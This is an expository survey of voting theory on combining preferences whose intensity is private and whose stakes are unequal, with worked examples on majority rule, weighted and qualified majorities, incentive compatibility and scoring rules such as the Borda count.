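# Combining preferences when their strength is private and stakes are unequal

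## Why counting votes can lose welfare

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. Under most of the voting rules it covers, each person reports only a favorite option or a ranking of all the options, not how much the choice matters to them. Leaving this out does little harm when the choice matters about equally to everyone. But when a few people have a great deal to gain and many have a little to lose, the vote can select the option that does less good overall. The obvious fix is to ask people how much they care, but that gives each of them a reason to exaggerate.

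Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, illustrate the problem with a housing dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city had proposed to permit taller buildings. The change would add affordable housing, but it would also alter the skyline and might throw shadows over existing homes. Suppose the city held a referendum. In the authors' example 10% of residents are renters who may lose their homes as rents rise, and 90% are homeowners who worry about the value of their property. Each renter gains 100 if the proposal passes, and each homeowner gains 1 if it fails. For a town of 100 residents the sums look like this:

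| Outcome | Who gains | Gain per person | Total gain | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 renters | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Reject | 90 homeowners | 1 | 90 | 90 |

Majority rule rejects the proposal by 90 votes to 10. The town gives up a total gain of 1,000 to secure one of 90.

Acceptance does more good than rejection as long as a renter gains more than nine times what a homeowner loses, because homeowners outnumber renters nine to one. In any vote between two options, the majority picks the worse one when the ratio of the minority's average gain to the majority's is larger than the ratio of majority to minority voters. At 55 votes to 45, the ratio of voters is only about 1.2, so a close vote can easily pick the worse option, though the loss is small unless the ratio of gains is much larger than that.

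In a second town, 90 residents again vote to reject and 10 to accept, but everyone, renter or owner, would gain exactly 1 from getting their way. Rejection is right here, because it produces a total gain of 90 rather than 10. The two towns produce identical ballots, so a rule that uses only the ballots must give the same result in each and cannot be right in both. Flanigan and colleagues think that real decisions often resemble the first town. They mention people with weak immune systems who are affected by mask requirements, people who rely on wheelchair ramps, and people who need public transit because they cannot afford a car. These cases are plausible, but nobody has measured the gains and losses.

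### Utility, intensity and stake

The numbers in the example are utilities, which measure how good an option is for a person. A renter's utility is 100 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities from the option chosen. (Using the average ranks the options the same way when the number of people is fixed.) In this literature, a "better" voting rule usually means one that leads to higher utilitarian welfare.

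Intensity is how strongly a person prefers one option to another, measured as the difference between their utilities for the two options on a scale that allows comparison between people. A stake is how much a person can gain or lose in the whole decision compared with others. With two options on the ballot, a person's intensity and stake are the same number, 100 for the renter and 1 for the homeowner. With three or more, a person has an intensity for every pair of options but only one stake, and it is not obvious how to compute that stake. Flanigan and colleagues compare someone whose utilities for three options are 1, 1 and 0 with someone whose utilities are 1, 0 and 0. The two have equal stakes if a stake is the gap between the best and worst options, but the first person has twice the stake of the second if it is the sum of utilities.

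An ordinal rule, such as majority rule, uses only how people rank the options. A cardinal rule also uses how strongly people say they prefer each option, for instance by adding up the scores voters give it.

An outsider can estimate some of the missing information. A city official who has never met the residents can still tell that a tenant facing a steep rent increase usually has more to lose than an owner facing a new shadow on the lawn. Flanigan and colleagues argue that estimating stakes is much easier than learning people's full preferences, because a stake is one number per voter and only has to be accurate relative to other voters' stakes. This advantage grows with the number of options. Their proposal to weight votes by stakes is practicable only because stakes are easier to estimate, although they concede that a city may be unable to defend extra votes for one group in public.

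The official cannot see how much each renter cares. One of the ten may have a job offer in another city and gain 5 from the proposal, while her neighbour, with two children in the local school, gains 300. To the official, both are tenants with expiring leases. An estimate of 100 per renter may be a good average and still be badly wrong for both women, and only they know by how much. A stake can be public, estimated or hidden, but intensity is private, so a rule that uses it has to get it from the person concerned.

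### Why asking for a number fails

Suppose the city asks every resident to give each outcome a number from 0 to 100, adds up the numbers and adopts the outcome with the higher total. If the residents of the first town answer honestly, acceptance wins by 1,000 to 90 and the problem is gone. But consider a resident, Anna, whose honest numbers are 60 for accepting and 40 for rejecting:

| Anna's answers | Accept | Reject | What she adds to the lead of "accept" |
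|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Exaggerated | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the other residents' answers put "reject" ahead by 50, Anna loses by being honest and wins by exaggerating. If they put it ahead by 200, or if "accept" already leads, she gets the same result either way. Exaggerating never hurts her, whatever the others write, so she may as well write 100 and 0. Everyone else can work this out too. Once the 90 homeowners write 100 for rejection and 0 for acceptance, and the other 10 voters do the reverse, rejection wins by 9,000 to 1,000. This is the same split as the original 90–10 vote, so the city learns nothing new from the more detailed ballot.

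A rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each person's best choice when the others are honest. Adding up scores is not incentive compatible. Majority rule between two options collects less information, but it is incentive compatible because voting for the option one likes less can only help that option win.

The incentive to exaggerate in this way extends beyond the example. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, study rules that choose the option with the highest weighted sum of reported utilities, for any number of people and options, with utilities between 0 and 1. If a person has some weight in the sum but no more than half of the total, she does at least as well by reporting 0 for her worst option and 1 for her best, whatever the others report. She does strictly better on average from this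 move, which Kikuchi and Koriyama call "extremization", if her report was not already that extreme and every combination of reports from the others is possible.

The argument leaves open what voters should report for options in the middle. *Preference Intensity Representation* (Núñez and Laslier, 2014) shows that two rules that add up points are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, up to a uniform change of scale. An extremal ballot is one that does not amount to an abstention and that no mixture of other ballots can reproduce. When scores run from 0 to 100, the extremal ballots contain only 0s and 100s, so they match the ballots of approval voting, in which a voter ticks every acceptable option. In a large electorate of strategic voters, the scores in between therefore add nothing. The equivalence does not hold in small electorates, so those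 scores might still be useful to a committee of seven.

Adding up scores is not the only cardinal rule that gives people a reason to lie. For a single decision without payments, Kikuchi and Koriyama show that every ex ante Pareto efficient rule does so, except dictatorship. A rule is ex ante Pareto efficient if no other rule would give someone a higher expected utility and everyone else at least as high a one, judged before people know what they will prefer. They first show that such a rule must maximise some weighted sum of utilities. If at least two people have positive weight, one of them has no more than half of the total and gains by extremizing. Dictatorship gives one person all the weight, so that person has no reason to lie, but it ignores everyone else's preferences.

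The theorem assumes only that preferences follow a continuous distribution in which every combination of utilities has some chance of occurring. People's preferences may be correlated, and some people may tend to have far more at stake than others. The theorem shows that any honest rule other than dictatorship must lose some welfare, but it doesn't show how much. The size of the loss matters most to anyone choosing a rule, and it could be trivial or very large.

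### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Every sum so far has assumed that a renter's 100 and a homeowner's 1 are in the same units. Many economists have denied that such comparisons have any scientific content, and Robbins (1932) gave the classic statement of this doubt. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch A choose. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B does from twice as much, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. Testing their blood, he added, would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins accepted that people make these comparisons every day and that public finance relies on them, but he regarded them as conventions that no observation could confirm. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with someone who has a spare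 ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He argues that people enjoy different things because they differ in genetic make-up, education and experience, but that the psychological laws connecting those traits to enjoyment are the same for everybody. We know these laws poorly and will often be wrong, above all about people from very different backgrounds, but a judgment can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether the admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art truly enjoy it or deceive themselves, but he thinks few public decisions depend on such cases.

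Harsanyi gives a reason to think that the estimates can be right or wrong, though he does not supply the test that Robbins asked for. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Robbins that observation alone cannot settle the comparisons, but denies that this makes them impossible. Observation alone does not settle how to translate one language into another either, and long-standing conventions settle what observation leaves open. Similarly, a society can assume a fixed link between utility and something observable, and compare people on that basis. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends the comparisons more directly, while granting that many modern economists reject them.

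A rough comparison is enough for the housing referendum, because acceptance remains the better outcome unless a homeowner's unit of utility is really worth more than eleven of a renter's. Nobody has to decide whether renters are happier than homeowners overall. As Harsanyi points out, a utilitarian needs to compare only differences in utility, because adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes the total for every option by the same amount.

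One way to avoid the issue is to put everyone on the same scale, with 1 for each person's best option and 0 for the worst, but this rescaling is not neutral. In a vote between two options it gives everyone a stake of 1, so majority rule can never choose the option with the lower total, and the renters' problem disappears by definition. Flanigan and colleagues observe that much theoretical work on voting makes an assumption of this type, and they question whether it holds where people's stakes differ dramatically. List reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman considers the rescaling legitimate if utility means only the satisfaction of preferences, though Hausman doubts that utilitarian welfare economics can rely on utility in that sense.

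Maximising the sum of utilities is only one possible aim. The philosopher John Rawls held that a society should judge its arrangements by how its worst-off members fare. When stated in terms of utility, that aim requires comparing people's levels of utility rather than their gains and losses. The two aims can conflict. Suppose a proposal would raise 10 rich residents from a utility of 500 to 600 and lower 90 poor ones from 10 to 9. The gains total 1,000 and the losses 90, as in the housing case, so the proposal increases the sum, but it leaves the worst-off with less. Majority rule failed the renters in the housing case, but here it would protect the poor, while a rule that gave more weight to larger stakes would override them. Someone who values an equal say for its own sake may prefer majority rule in both cases and accept the loss of welfare.

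### What kinds of evidence there are

Theorems about average performance assume a spread of intensities in the population and find the rule with the highest expected welfare, so their conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption. Worst-case theorems give guarantees that hold for any set of utilities without that assumption, but they have to account for situations that may hardly ever arise. Other theorems predict how people who calculate carefully would fill in ballots on which a strong claim uses up votes or credits they could have used elsewhere. Experiments test whether real people behave that way. In a laboratory, experimenters know what each outcome is worth to participants because they pay a set amount for it, but the sums are small. Field trials deal with issues that people already care about, but nobody can observe the utilities directly. Opinion surveys and institutions that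 already give some members more votes than others provide evidence about what people will accept, which is a separate question from whether welfare rises. The remaining work concerns people who judge the outputs of AI systems, usually by choosing the better of two answers. Developers pool very large numbers of these choices, which, like votes, do not record how much better the preferred answer was.

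## The best rule on average for a yes-or-no decision

The simplest case is a single choice between a reform and the status quo. Each person's value for the reform is the utility she would gain from it compared with the status quo, which is negative if she would lose. Only she knows her value, but everyone, including the designer of the rule, knows how likely each possible value is for each person. These probabilities can differ between people, so the designer may know that a tenant is more likely than an owner to care a great deal about rent policy. The values are independent, so knowing one person's value doesn't help predict anyone else's. No money changes hands, and the group makes only this one decision, so nobody can give way now in exchange for getting her way later.

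Everyone reports a value, and the rule turns the reports into a probability of adopting the reform. The probability is usually 0 or 1, but some rules use a coin toss. The task is to find the incentive compatible rule with the highest expected welfare.

### Why reported intensity cannot raise expected welfare

Suppose Anna likes the reform, and it is worth either 1 or 9 to her. If the others report honestly, the reform's chance of passing depends on the number she reports but not on her true value, because people's values are independent. Her expected utility is her true value multiplied by that chance, so she wants the chance to be as high as possible whether her value is 1 or 9. If reporting 9 gave the reform a better chance than reporting 1, she would report 9 even when her value was 1. She is honest in both cases only if the two reports give the reform the same chance. If she dislikes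 the reform, she wants the chance to be as low as possible, so by the same reasoning she is honest only if every negative report gives the reform the same chance.

Under any incentive compatible rule, then, two numbers sum up Anna's influence: the reform's chance of passing when she favours it, c⁺, and its chance when she opposes it, c⁻. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, use this result to calculate welfare. Let p be the probability that Anna favours the reform, G her average gain if she does, and L her average loss if she does not. Her expected utility is

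p × G × c⁺ − (1 − p) × L × c⁻

and expected welfare is the sum of such terms over all the voters. Nothing else about the rule affects it.

The last step is to replace any incentive compatible rule that uses intensities with an ordinal rule, which asks people only for a yes or a no. For each possible group of supporters, the ordinal rule adopts the reform with the same probability as the original rule did on average when exactly those people favoured it. Everyone's c⁺ and c⁻ stay the same, so expected welfare does too. The designer therefore loses no expected welfare by leaving intensity off the ballot.

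Intensity can still affect the outcome in particular cases. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) gives an example with two people whose values are −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely. The reform passes if both favour it, goes to a coin toss if their values cancel out exactly, and fails otherwise. A supporter with a value of 2 gets a coin toss against an opponent with −2 and loses to one with −1, while a supporter with a value of 1 gets a coin toss against −1 and loses to −2. Both supporters have a 5/8 chance of getting the reform, so neither has any reason to lie. The pair's expected welfare is 0.75, the same as under an ordinary vote with a coin toss to break ties. A designer who knew both values and adopted the reform whenever they added up to more than 0 would achieve 0.875, which is more than any rule that gives people no reason to lie can achieve.

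### Weighting votes by expected stakes

The designer now needs only a decision for each possible group of supporters. He doesn't know how much each person would gain or lose, but he knows the averages, and *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (Azrieli, 2015 draft) shows how to use them. For each group, he adds up the supporters' expected gains and everyone else's expected losses, and adopts the reform if the gains are larger.

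This is a weighted majority rule, which becomes clear if we add to both sides of the comparison the losses that supporters would expect if they were opponents. The right-hand side is then the total loss the electorate would expect if everyone were an opponent, a fixed number that serves as the quota. On the left, each supporter's voting weight is her expected gain as a supporter plus her expected loss as an opponent. For example, if Anna would gain 7 or lose 3 on average, and two neighbours would each gain 1 or lose 3, her weight is 10, theirs are 4 each, and the quota is 9. Anna can pass the reform alone, because her gain of 7 exceeds the neighbours' joint loss of 6, but they cannot pass it without her.

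As under simple majority, nobody has a reason to vote against her own preference, whatever she believes about the others. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, prove that a weighted majority rule of this kind maximises expected welfare among all incentive compatible rules. They also show that only weighted majority rules are "interim incentive efficient", meaning that no other incentive compatible rule would leave everyone at least as well off, and someone better off, judged once each person knows her own preference. So even a designer who cares more about some people's welfare than others' has no reason to choose a different type of rule. Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem says that every efficient rule except dictatorship gives people reason to lie. The results are consistent because Kikuchi and Koriyama's standard of efficiency compares a rule with all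 others, including those that would work only if people were honest against their own interests.

A committee of five shows how much the weights can matter. One member has an expected stake of 5 and the other four have stakes of 2 each. The stakes are symmetric, meaning that each member gains as much from getting her way on either side, and each is equally likely to be for or against. Count welfare as the total stake of the members who get their way. The results depend on how many of the four agree with the member whose stake is 5:

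| Others who agree with her | Chance | Welfare, weighted majority | Welfare, simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 7 | 6 |
| 0 | 1/16 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected welfare | | 147/16 = 9.19 | 143/16 = 8.94 |

The two rules give different results only when she has exactly one ally. Under simple majority, the three members whose stakes add up to 6 then win, whereas weighted majority favors the two whose stakes add up to 7. This happens in a quarter of votes, and simple majority achieves 1 less each time, so its expected loss is 0.25, or 2.7% of what weighted majority achieves. The percentage is small partly because any method of choosing satisfies somebody. A coin toss would achieve 6.5 on average, and simple majority's improvement over that is about 9% smaller than weighted majority's.

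The weights depend on each member's average stake, so they don't adjust when her stake varies around that average. Suppose that the member with an expected stake of 5 has a stake of 1 half the time and 9 the other half, and that only she knows which. The weighted rule still yields 9.19. If the committee also knew her stake, it could follow her when it was 9 and follow the majority of the others when it was 1, using her vote to break ties. It would then average 9.59. It can't do this because she would claim a stake of 9 even when her stake was 1. In this example, privacy lowers the committee's average by 0.41, which is more than it would lose by giving everyone one vote.

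The weights also have to be roughly right. Giving this member a weight of 5 raises welfare only if her true average stake is above 4. Otherwise, she and one ally have less at stake than the three people they defeat. If her true average stake is only 3, the committee would do better with simple majority. Overestimating her stake lowers welfare but doesn't change anyone's incentive to vote honestly.

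All this assumes that the designer cannot penalize strong claims. In *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, Kwiek (2017) lets the designer use penalties to get people to reveal the intensity of their preferences. Because penalties waste welfare, weights fixed in advance are still the best choice unless intensities vary a good deal.

### Voters who look alike in advance

Often the designer has no basis for telling voters apart. If everyone's value follows the same distribution, everyone gets the same weight, and only the number of votes needed to pass the reform remains to be settled. With k supporters among n voters, the expected gain is k × G and the expected loss is (n − k) × L. The gain is larger when

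k > n × L / (G + L)

so the best rule is a qualified majority rule whose threshold is the smallest whole number above n × L / (G + L).

Among ten people, if supporters gain 1 on average and opponents lose 2, the threshold is seven votes. With seven supporters, the average total gain is 7 and the average total loss is 6, but with six supporters the gain is 6 and the loss is 8. If supporters gain 3 on average and opponents lose 1, three votes are enough. When average gains and losses are equal, the formula gives simple majority.

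The housing referendum fits this model if the city knows what renters and homeowners have at stake but not which residents belong to each group. In the first town, a supporter gains 100 and an opponent loses 1, so the formula gives a threshold of one vote. One supporter could then outvote 99 opponents, which a city might not accept. In the second town, everyone has 1 at stake, so the threshold is 51 votes out of 100. The ballots are identical in the two towns, but a designer who knows the average stakes on each side can set a different threshold in each.

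The political scientist Douglas Rae began this research in 1969, and Taylor was among those who generalised his results in 1972. As Schmitz and Tröger describe it, the early work compared qualified majority rules when everyone's gain or loss is the same size. Welfare then rises with the number of people who get their way, and simple majority makes that number as large as possible in every vote, even if some people are more likely than others to favour the reform. If people lose more from an unwanted reform than they gain from a wanted one, which Rae called having "positional preferences", any qualified majority may be best.

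Schmitz and Tröger add uncertainty about intensity. They assume that voters are alike in advance, that neither option has an advantage, and that values are independent. Under these assumptions, they show that simple majority has the highest expected welfare among all anonymous incentive compatible rules, including those in which voters report intensities. Because all voters face the same prospects, they rank the anonymous rules in the same way, and nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. Each voter compares only her own possible futures, such as being healthy and caring little about the health budget, or being sick and caring a lot. Even after she learns her value, no other incentive compatible rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike would serve her better, however strongly she feels.

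### What changes when values are correlated

These proofs rely on people's values being independent. If Anna can infer something about her neighbours' values from her own, then the chance she expects the reform to have after a given report depends on what she really feels as well as on what she reports. Two supporters with different intensities may then expect different results from the same ballot, so the argument that their reports must give the reform the same chance no longer holds.

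Simple majority can remain the best rule even when people's values are correlated. Schmitz and Tröger mention a possible military threat, which would make everyone more inclined to favour defence spending. If a higher value for one person makes high values likelier for the others, in a precise sense that statisticians call affiliation, simple majority is still the best of the anonymous rules under which honesty is optimal whatever the others do. It can fail to be best when the minority tends to care more. In their example, three people have values of −3, −1, 1 or 3. With probability 1/2, the reform is of a kind that most people value at −1 and an occasional person values at 3. Otherwise, most people value it at 1 and an occasional person values it at −3. When one person favours the reform and two oppose it, it is probably of the first kind. The supporter then gains 3 while the opponents lose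 2 between them, so it would be better to pass the reform, but a majority vote rejects it. When two favour it and one opposes, it would be better to reject it for the same reason, but a majority vote passes it.

The best rule that keeps honesty optimal whatever the others do is to follow a unanimous vote and toss a coin otherwise. A stranger rule, which adopts the reform if an odd number of people favour it, does better still. A lone supporter then wins, and so does a lone opponent, because two votes in favour are an even number. Voters have reason to be honest because each can infer from her own value which kind of reform she is probably facing. Someone with a value of 3 expects the other two to oppose, so her vote makes her the only supporter and the reform passes. Someone with a value of 1 expects the other two to agree with her, so her vote brings the number of supporters to three and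 the reform also passes. Schmitz and Tröger call the rule "rather fragile", since voters who misjudge the others have good reason to vote against the option they want. The rule uses only yes and no votes, and they leave open whether the best rule for correlated values would ever need reported intensities.

### The price of one person, one vote

Weighted majority gives some people's votes more weight than others', which many groups cannot accept for legal or moral reasons. An anonymous rule must give the same result regardless of who cast which ballot. An anonymous ordinal rule can therefore depend only on the number of supporters, and the best such rule is a qualified majority. In *The price of 'one person, one vote'*, Azrieli (2018) studies how much welfare a group loses by using a qualified majority instead of the best weighted rule, and what makes the loss large or small.

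In the committee of five the price was 2.7%. Keep the total of the stakes at 13, keep the odds even, and spread the stakes more or less evenly:

| Stakes | Weighted majority | Simple majority | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 each | 8.94 | 8.94 | 0% |
| 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 9.00 | 8.94 | 0.7% |
| 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9.19 | 8.94 | 2.7% |
| 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11.00 | 8.94 | 18.8% |

Simple majority yields the same welfare in every row, because every member has the same chance of being on the winning side and only the total stake counts. The weighted rule yields more welfare when stakes are more unequal, because siding with the person who has more at stake then brings a larger gain. Azrieli proves more generally that, for symmetric stakes and when everyone is equally likely to favour the reform, shifting some stake from a person with less to a person with more never lowers the price. He also shows that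 the price never rises as opinion becomes more lopsided. If each member of the original committee favours the reform with probability 0.9, the pattern of votes on which the two rules disagree occurs in about 3% of decisions rather than 25%, because most votes are won by a wide margin.

The percentage of welfare lost under simple majority is highest when one person has nearly everything at stake and the others are close to indifferent. In a large electorate with even odds, that person gets what she wants only about half the time, so the loss approaches 50%. Azrieli's 2015 draft gives a figure of nearly 100% (about 99% for 10,000 voters) because he subtracts the losers' stakes from the winners', so winning half the time counts as no gain. The rule performs equally badly on either measure, so the percentage means little without its baseline.

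These patterns can fail when people differ in how likely they are to favour the reform. Azrieli gives an example with four voters whose stakes are 4, 3, 3 and 1. The first nearly always favours the reform, the last nearly always opposes it, and the other two could go either way. The best anonymous rule breaks ties in favour of the reform because the voter with the largest stake very likely supports it. If her stake grows a little, the stakes become more unequal, but the loss from requiring an anonymous rule falls because the tie-break becomes a better guess.

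### Using intensity when names are off limits

The proof that intensity is useless has a gap when the rule must be anonymous. Its last step replaces a rule that uses intensities with an ordinal one, which may have to treat voters differently by name even if the original rule did not. This is not a problem if all voters are alike in advance, but if they differ, the designer might do better with an anonymous cardinal rule than with any qualified majority.

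With two voters that never happens. Azrieli and colleagues show that one of two ordinal rules is always best: adopt the reform if at least one person wants it, or only if both do. Their proof puts a limit on each person's influence. If p₁ is the probability that the first voter favours the reform, then the second voter's c⁺ and c⁻ must satisfy

p₁ × c₂⁺ − (1 − p₁) × c₂⁻ ≤ p₁²

To derive this, suppose the second voter fills in her ballot as if she had drawn her value from the first voter's distribution. The two ballots then have the same odds, and an anonymous rule gives the same result when they swap places, so the cases in which one is in favour and the other against cancel out, leaving p₁², the chance that both are in favour, as an upper limit. This limit does not depend on her stake, so the rule cannot give her more influence for having more to lose. A matching limit applies to the first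 voter. At the optimum both limits hold with equality, and the remaining possibilities lie on a line between the two ordinal rules. Welfare changes at a constant rate along this line, so one of the two rules must be best.

With three or more voters, a cardinal rule is sometimes best. Azrieli and colleagues give an example with three people and four possible values: −100, −1, 1 and 10. Two of the people have high stakes, and their values are almost always 10 or −100, with equal probability. The third person's value is almost always 1 or −1, also with equal probability. Each person's other two values have a tiny probability, and the welfare figures below are limits as that probability goes to zero.

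The best qualified majority is unanimity, because when only two of the three favour the reform, there is nearly a two-thirds chance that the one against it is a high-stakes person who would lose 100. All three favour the reform one time in eight and then gain 10 + 10 + 1, so expected welfare under unanimity is 21/8, or about 2.6. But unanimity also lets the third person block a reform worth 20 to the others to avoid losing 1.

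The cardinal rule adopts the reform in the following cases, and rejects it in all others:

| Reports, in any order | Reform under the cardinal rule | Reform under unanimity | Occurs if everyone is honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10, 10, −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1, 1, −100 | Yes | No | Almost never |
| −100, −100, −100 | Yes | No | Almost never |

The gain comes from the second row, where both high-stakes people favour the reform and the third person opposes it. This happens one time in eight, and adopting the reform then adds 10 + 10 − 1 = 19, so expected welfare rises by 19/8, to 5. The best weighted rule could achieve only slightly more if ballots carried names, so in this example nearly all the welfare lost under one person, one vote comes from using only yes and no votes.

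The third person has no reason to exaggerate because the rule adopts the reform when all three people report that they would lose 100, absurd as that looks. Without that row, she could report −100 instead of −1 whenever she opposed the reform, and block it just as she does under unanimity. With it, exaggerating stops the reform when the other two both want it but causes it to pass when both oppose it. Each of these cases has probability 1/4, so the reform passes with probability 1/4 whatever she reports. The row with 1, 1 and −100 similarly removes the high-stakes people's reason to misreport. For a supporter among them, the reform passes with probability 1/2 whether she reports 10 or 1, and for an opponent, it passes with probability 0 whether she reports −100 or −1.

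So the earlier result still holds, and nobody improves her chances by claiming to care more. The reported numbers take the place of names because a 10 almost certainly comes from a high-stakes person, and a −1 from the person with little to lose. The two high-stakes people can therefore have more influence than the third, even though the rule is anonymous. In other versions of the three-person example, the cardinal rule nearly doubles expected welfare, and with more people the ratio can be even higher.

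The balance depends on the odds being exactly even. Suppose each high-stakes person favours the reform with probability 0.6, and the third person opposes it. If she honestly reports −1, the reform passes whenever both of the others want it, which is 36% of the time. If she reports −100, it passes only when both of them oppose it, which is 16% of the time, so she will report −100. If the other two still reported honestly, the group would reject reforms that both of them want and adopt some that cost each of them 100. Expected welfare would drop from 5 to about −12, far worse than never reforming anything. If the probability were 0.4 instead, a high-stakes supporter would have a better chance of getting the reform by reporting 1 than by reporting her true 10.

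A designer can adjust the rule for different odds, but both he and the voters have to know those odds exactly. Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions depend "in a delicate way" on the distributions of values. They add that cardinal rules are ruled out if honesty has to be optimal whatever the others do. A qualified majority also relies on estimates, because someone has to choose the threshold, but a bad estimate only puts the threshold in the wrong place. Voters who know nothing about one another still have every reason to vote for what they want.

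## The best rule on average among three or more options

In a yes-or-no vote, Anna can only raise or lower the reform's chance of passing, and she wants the same thing however strongly she feels. With a third option, she can give up some chance of her favourite in return for a lower chance of her worst. Suppose she and Ben have to choose a site for a shared workshop. Each values their best site at 1 and their worst at 0. Anna's best site is Ben's worst and vice versa, and both rank a third site in the middle. They agree to take the middle site if both ask for it, and otherwise to toss a coin between the other two. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to Anna, so she will ask for the middle site if she values it at 0.9 but not if she values it at 0.1. Her ranking is the same in both cases, but her intensity can change the outcome. She has no reason to lie, whatever Ben does, and nobody pays anything.

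Börgers and Postl (2009) studied this situation for two people whose rankings are opposed and whose values for the compromise are private and drawn independently from the same distribution. Total utility is highest if the pair compromises whenever the two values add up to more than 1. But if the rule uses reported values, anyone who prefers the compromise to the coin toss will report 1 and anyone else will report 0. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2014) summarises Börgers and Postl's simulations as showing that the best honest rule often loses little. Anna and Ben's agreement suggests why. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the pair averages a total of 1 by always tossing the coin, 1.125 under the agreement, and 1.167 if both values are known.

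### Points for each rank

On most ballots, people only rank the options. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, work out the best use of these rankings. They assume that people rank honestly and that each person's utility for each option is an independent draw from the same distribution. Anna's ranking then shows the order of her draws but not their values. The designer's best estimate of her utility for her second choice is the average value of the second-highest draw. An option's expected total utility is the sum of these estimates across all voters.

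The best ordinal rule therefore gives each option points equal to the expected utility of the rank it received, and picks the option with the most points. Rules that give fixed points for each rank are called scoring rules. Subtracting a constant from all the points, or rescaling them, doesn't change the winner, so the last rank can get 0 and the first rank 1:

points for a rank = (expected utility of that rank − expected utility of the last) / (expected utility of the first − expected utility of the last)

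If the utilities of three options are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the lowest averages 1/4, the middle one 1/2 and the highest 3/4. The formula gives scores of 0, 1/2 and 1. These scores are equally spaced, so the rule is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method in which each place in a ranking is worth one more point than the place below.

Suppose five people rank the options A, B, C and three rank them B, C, A:

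| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected total utility | 4.5 | 4.75 | 2.75 |

B wins, although five of the eight people prefer A to B. Those five rank B just below A, so each expects to lose only 1/4 if B wins instead of A, for a total of 1.25. The other three rank A last, so each expects to gain 1/2, for a total of 1.5. With more than two options, a ranking already contains some information about the intensity of preferences.

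The points depend on the distribution of utilities. If low utilities are common and high ones rare, as in an exponential distribution, the middle rank gets only 1/3 of a point, and A beats B by 5 to 4.67. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that whenever higher utilities are less likely than lower ones, the best rule moves towards plurality voting, where only first places count. When higher utilities are more likely, it moves towards negative voting, where only last places count. Using an approximation, they also find that if the aim is Rawls's, to do the best for the worst-off person, the best rule is closer to negative voting. For three options with evenly spread utilities, the middle rank then rises from 0.5 points to 0.75.

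Because everyone's utilities come from the same distribution, the designer cannot know in advance that some people have more at stake. Kim's *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (2013) allows the distributions to differ between people. The best ordinal rule is still a scoring rule, but each person's points for a rank equal the utility she is expected to get from the option she puts there. If the expected utility gaps between a tenant's ranks are ten times an owner's, the tenant's points should be ten times as far apart. This extends the weighted majority rule from two options to many.

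### When honest rankings are safe

Apesteguia and colleagues assume that people rank the options honestly. Kim shows that people have reason to do so when their utilities are independent and no option is expected to be more popular than another. Before Anna votes, the other people's points are then equally likely to favour any option. The option she ranks first gets the best chance of winning, the one she ranks second gets the next best, and so on, so she should rank them in her true order. Essentially every ordinal rule that is efficient among ordinal rules is then incentive compatible, with at most a change to how it breaks ties.

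Ranking options honestly can stop being a voter's best choice once some options are known to be popular. In one of Kim's examples, two people use the Borda count and break ties at random. Anna ranks the options A, B, C, but she is almost sure that the other person ranks A last and is equally likely to put B or C first. If his order is B, C, A, then B wins whether she is honest or puts B first. If his order is C, B, A, honesty leads to a three-way tie, while putting B first makes B win. If B is worth 0.9 to her, she gets 0.63 on average from the tie and 0.9 from putting B first.

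Voters usually have some idea which options are popular, so the condition is demanding. Kim also cites a 2004 theorem by Majumdar and Sen, which implies that the positive result is fragile. If people can have any ranking, then for almost any other independent distribution of rankings, dictatorship is the only incentive compatible ordinal rule that respects unanimous first choices and doesn't use chance. Gershkov and colleagues require honesty to be optimal whatever other voters do, so their point that scoring rules can be manipulated is consistent with Kim's result.

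### A ballot with two kinds of second place

If the conditions for honest rankings hold, a cardinal rule can do better still. Kim adds one piece of information to the ranking: whether a person's value for her middle option is above or below a cutoff. In his example with two people and three options, everyone values the best option at 1 and the worst at 0, all rankings are equally likely, and the value of the middle option is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cutoff is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A person above it gives her middle option 0.85 points and a person below it gives 0.35, which are the average values in the two groups. If the other person is honest, these are Anna's prospects:

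| Points for her middle option | Chance of favourite | Chance of middle | Chance of worst | Expected utility if middle is worth 0.9 | Expected utility if middle is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.35 | 66.7% | 27.4% | 5.9% | 0.91 | 0.69 |

If Anna gives more points to the middle option, she lowers her favourite's chance by about 14 percentage points and raises the middle option's by 20. This benefits her only if she values the middle option at more than 0.71. The cutoff must equal this value, because someone at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two ballots.

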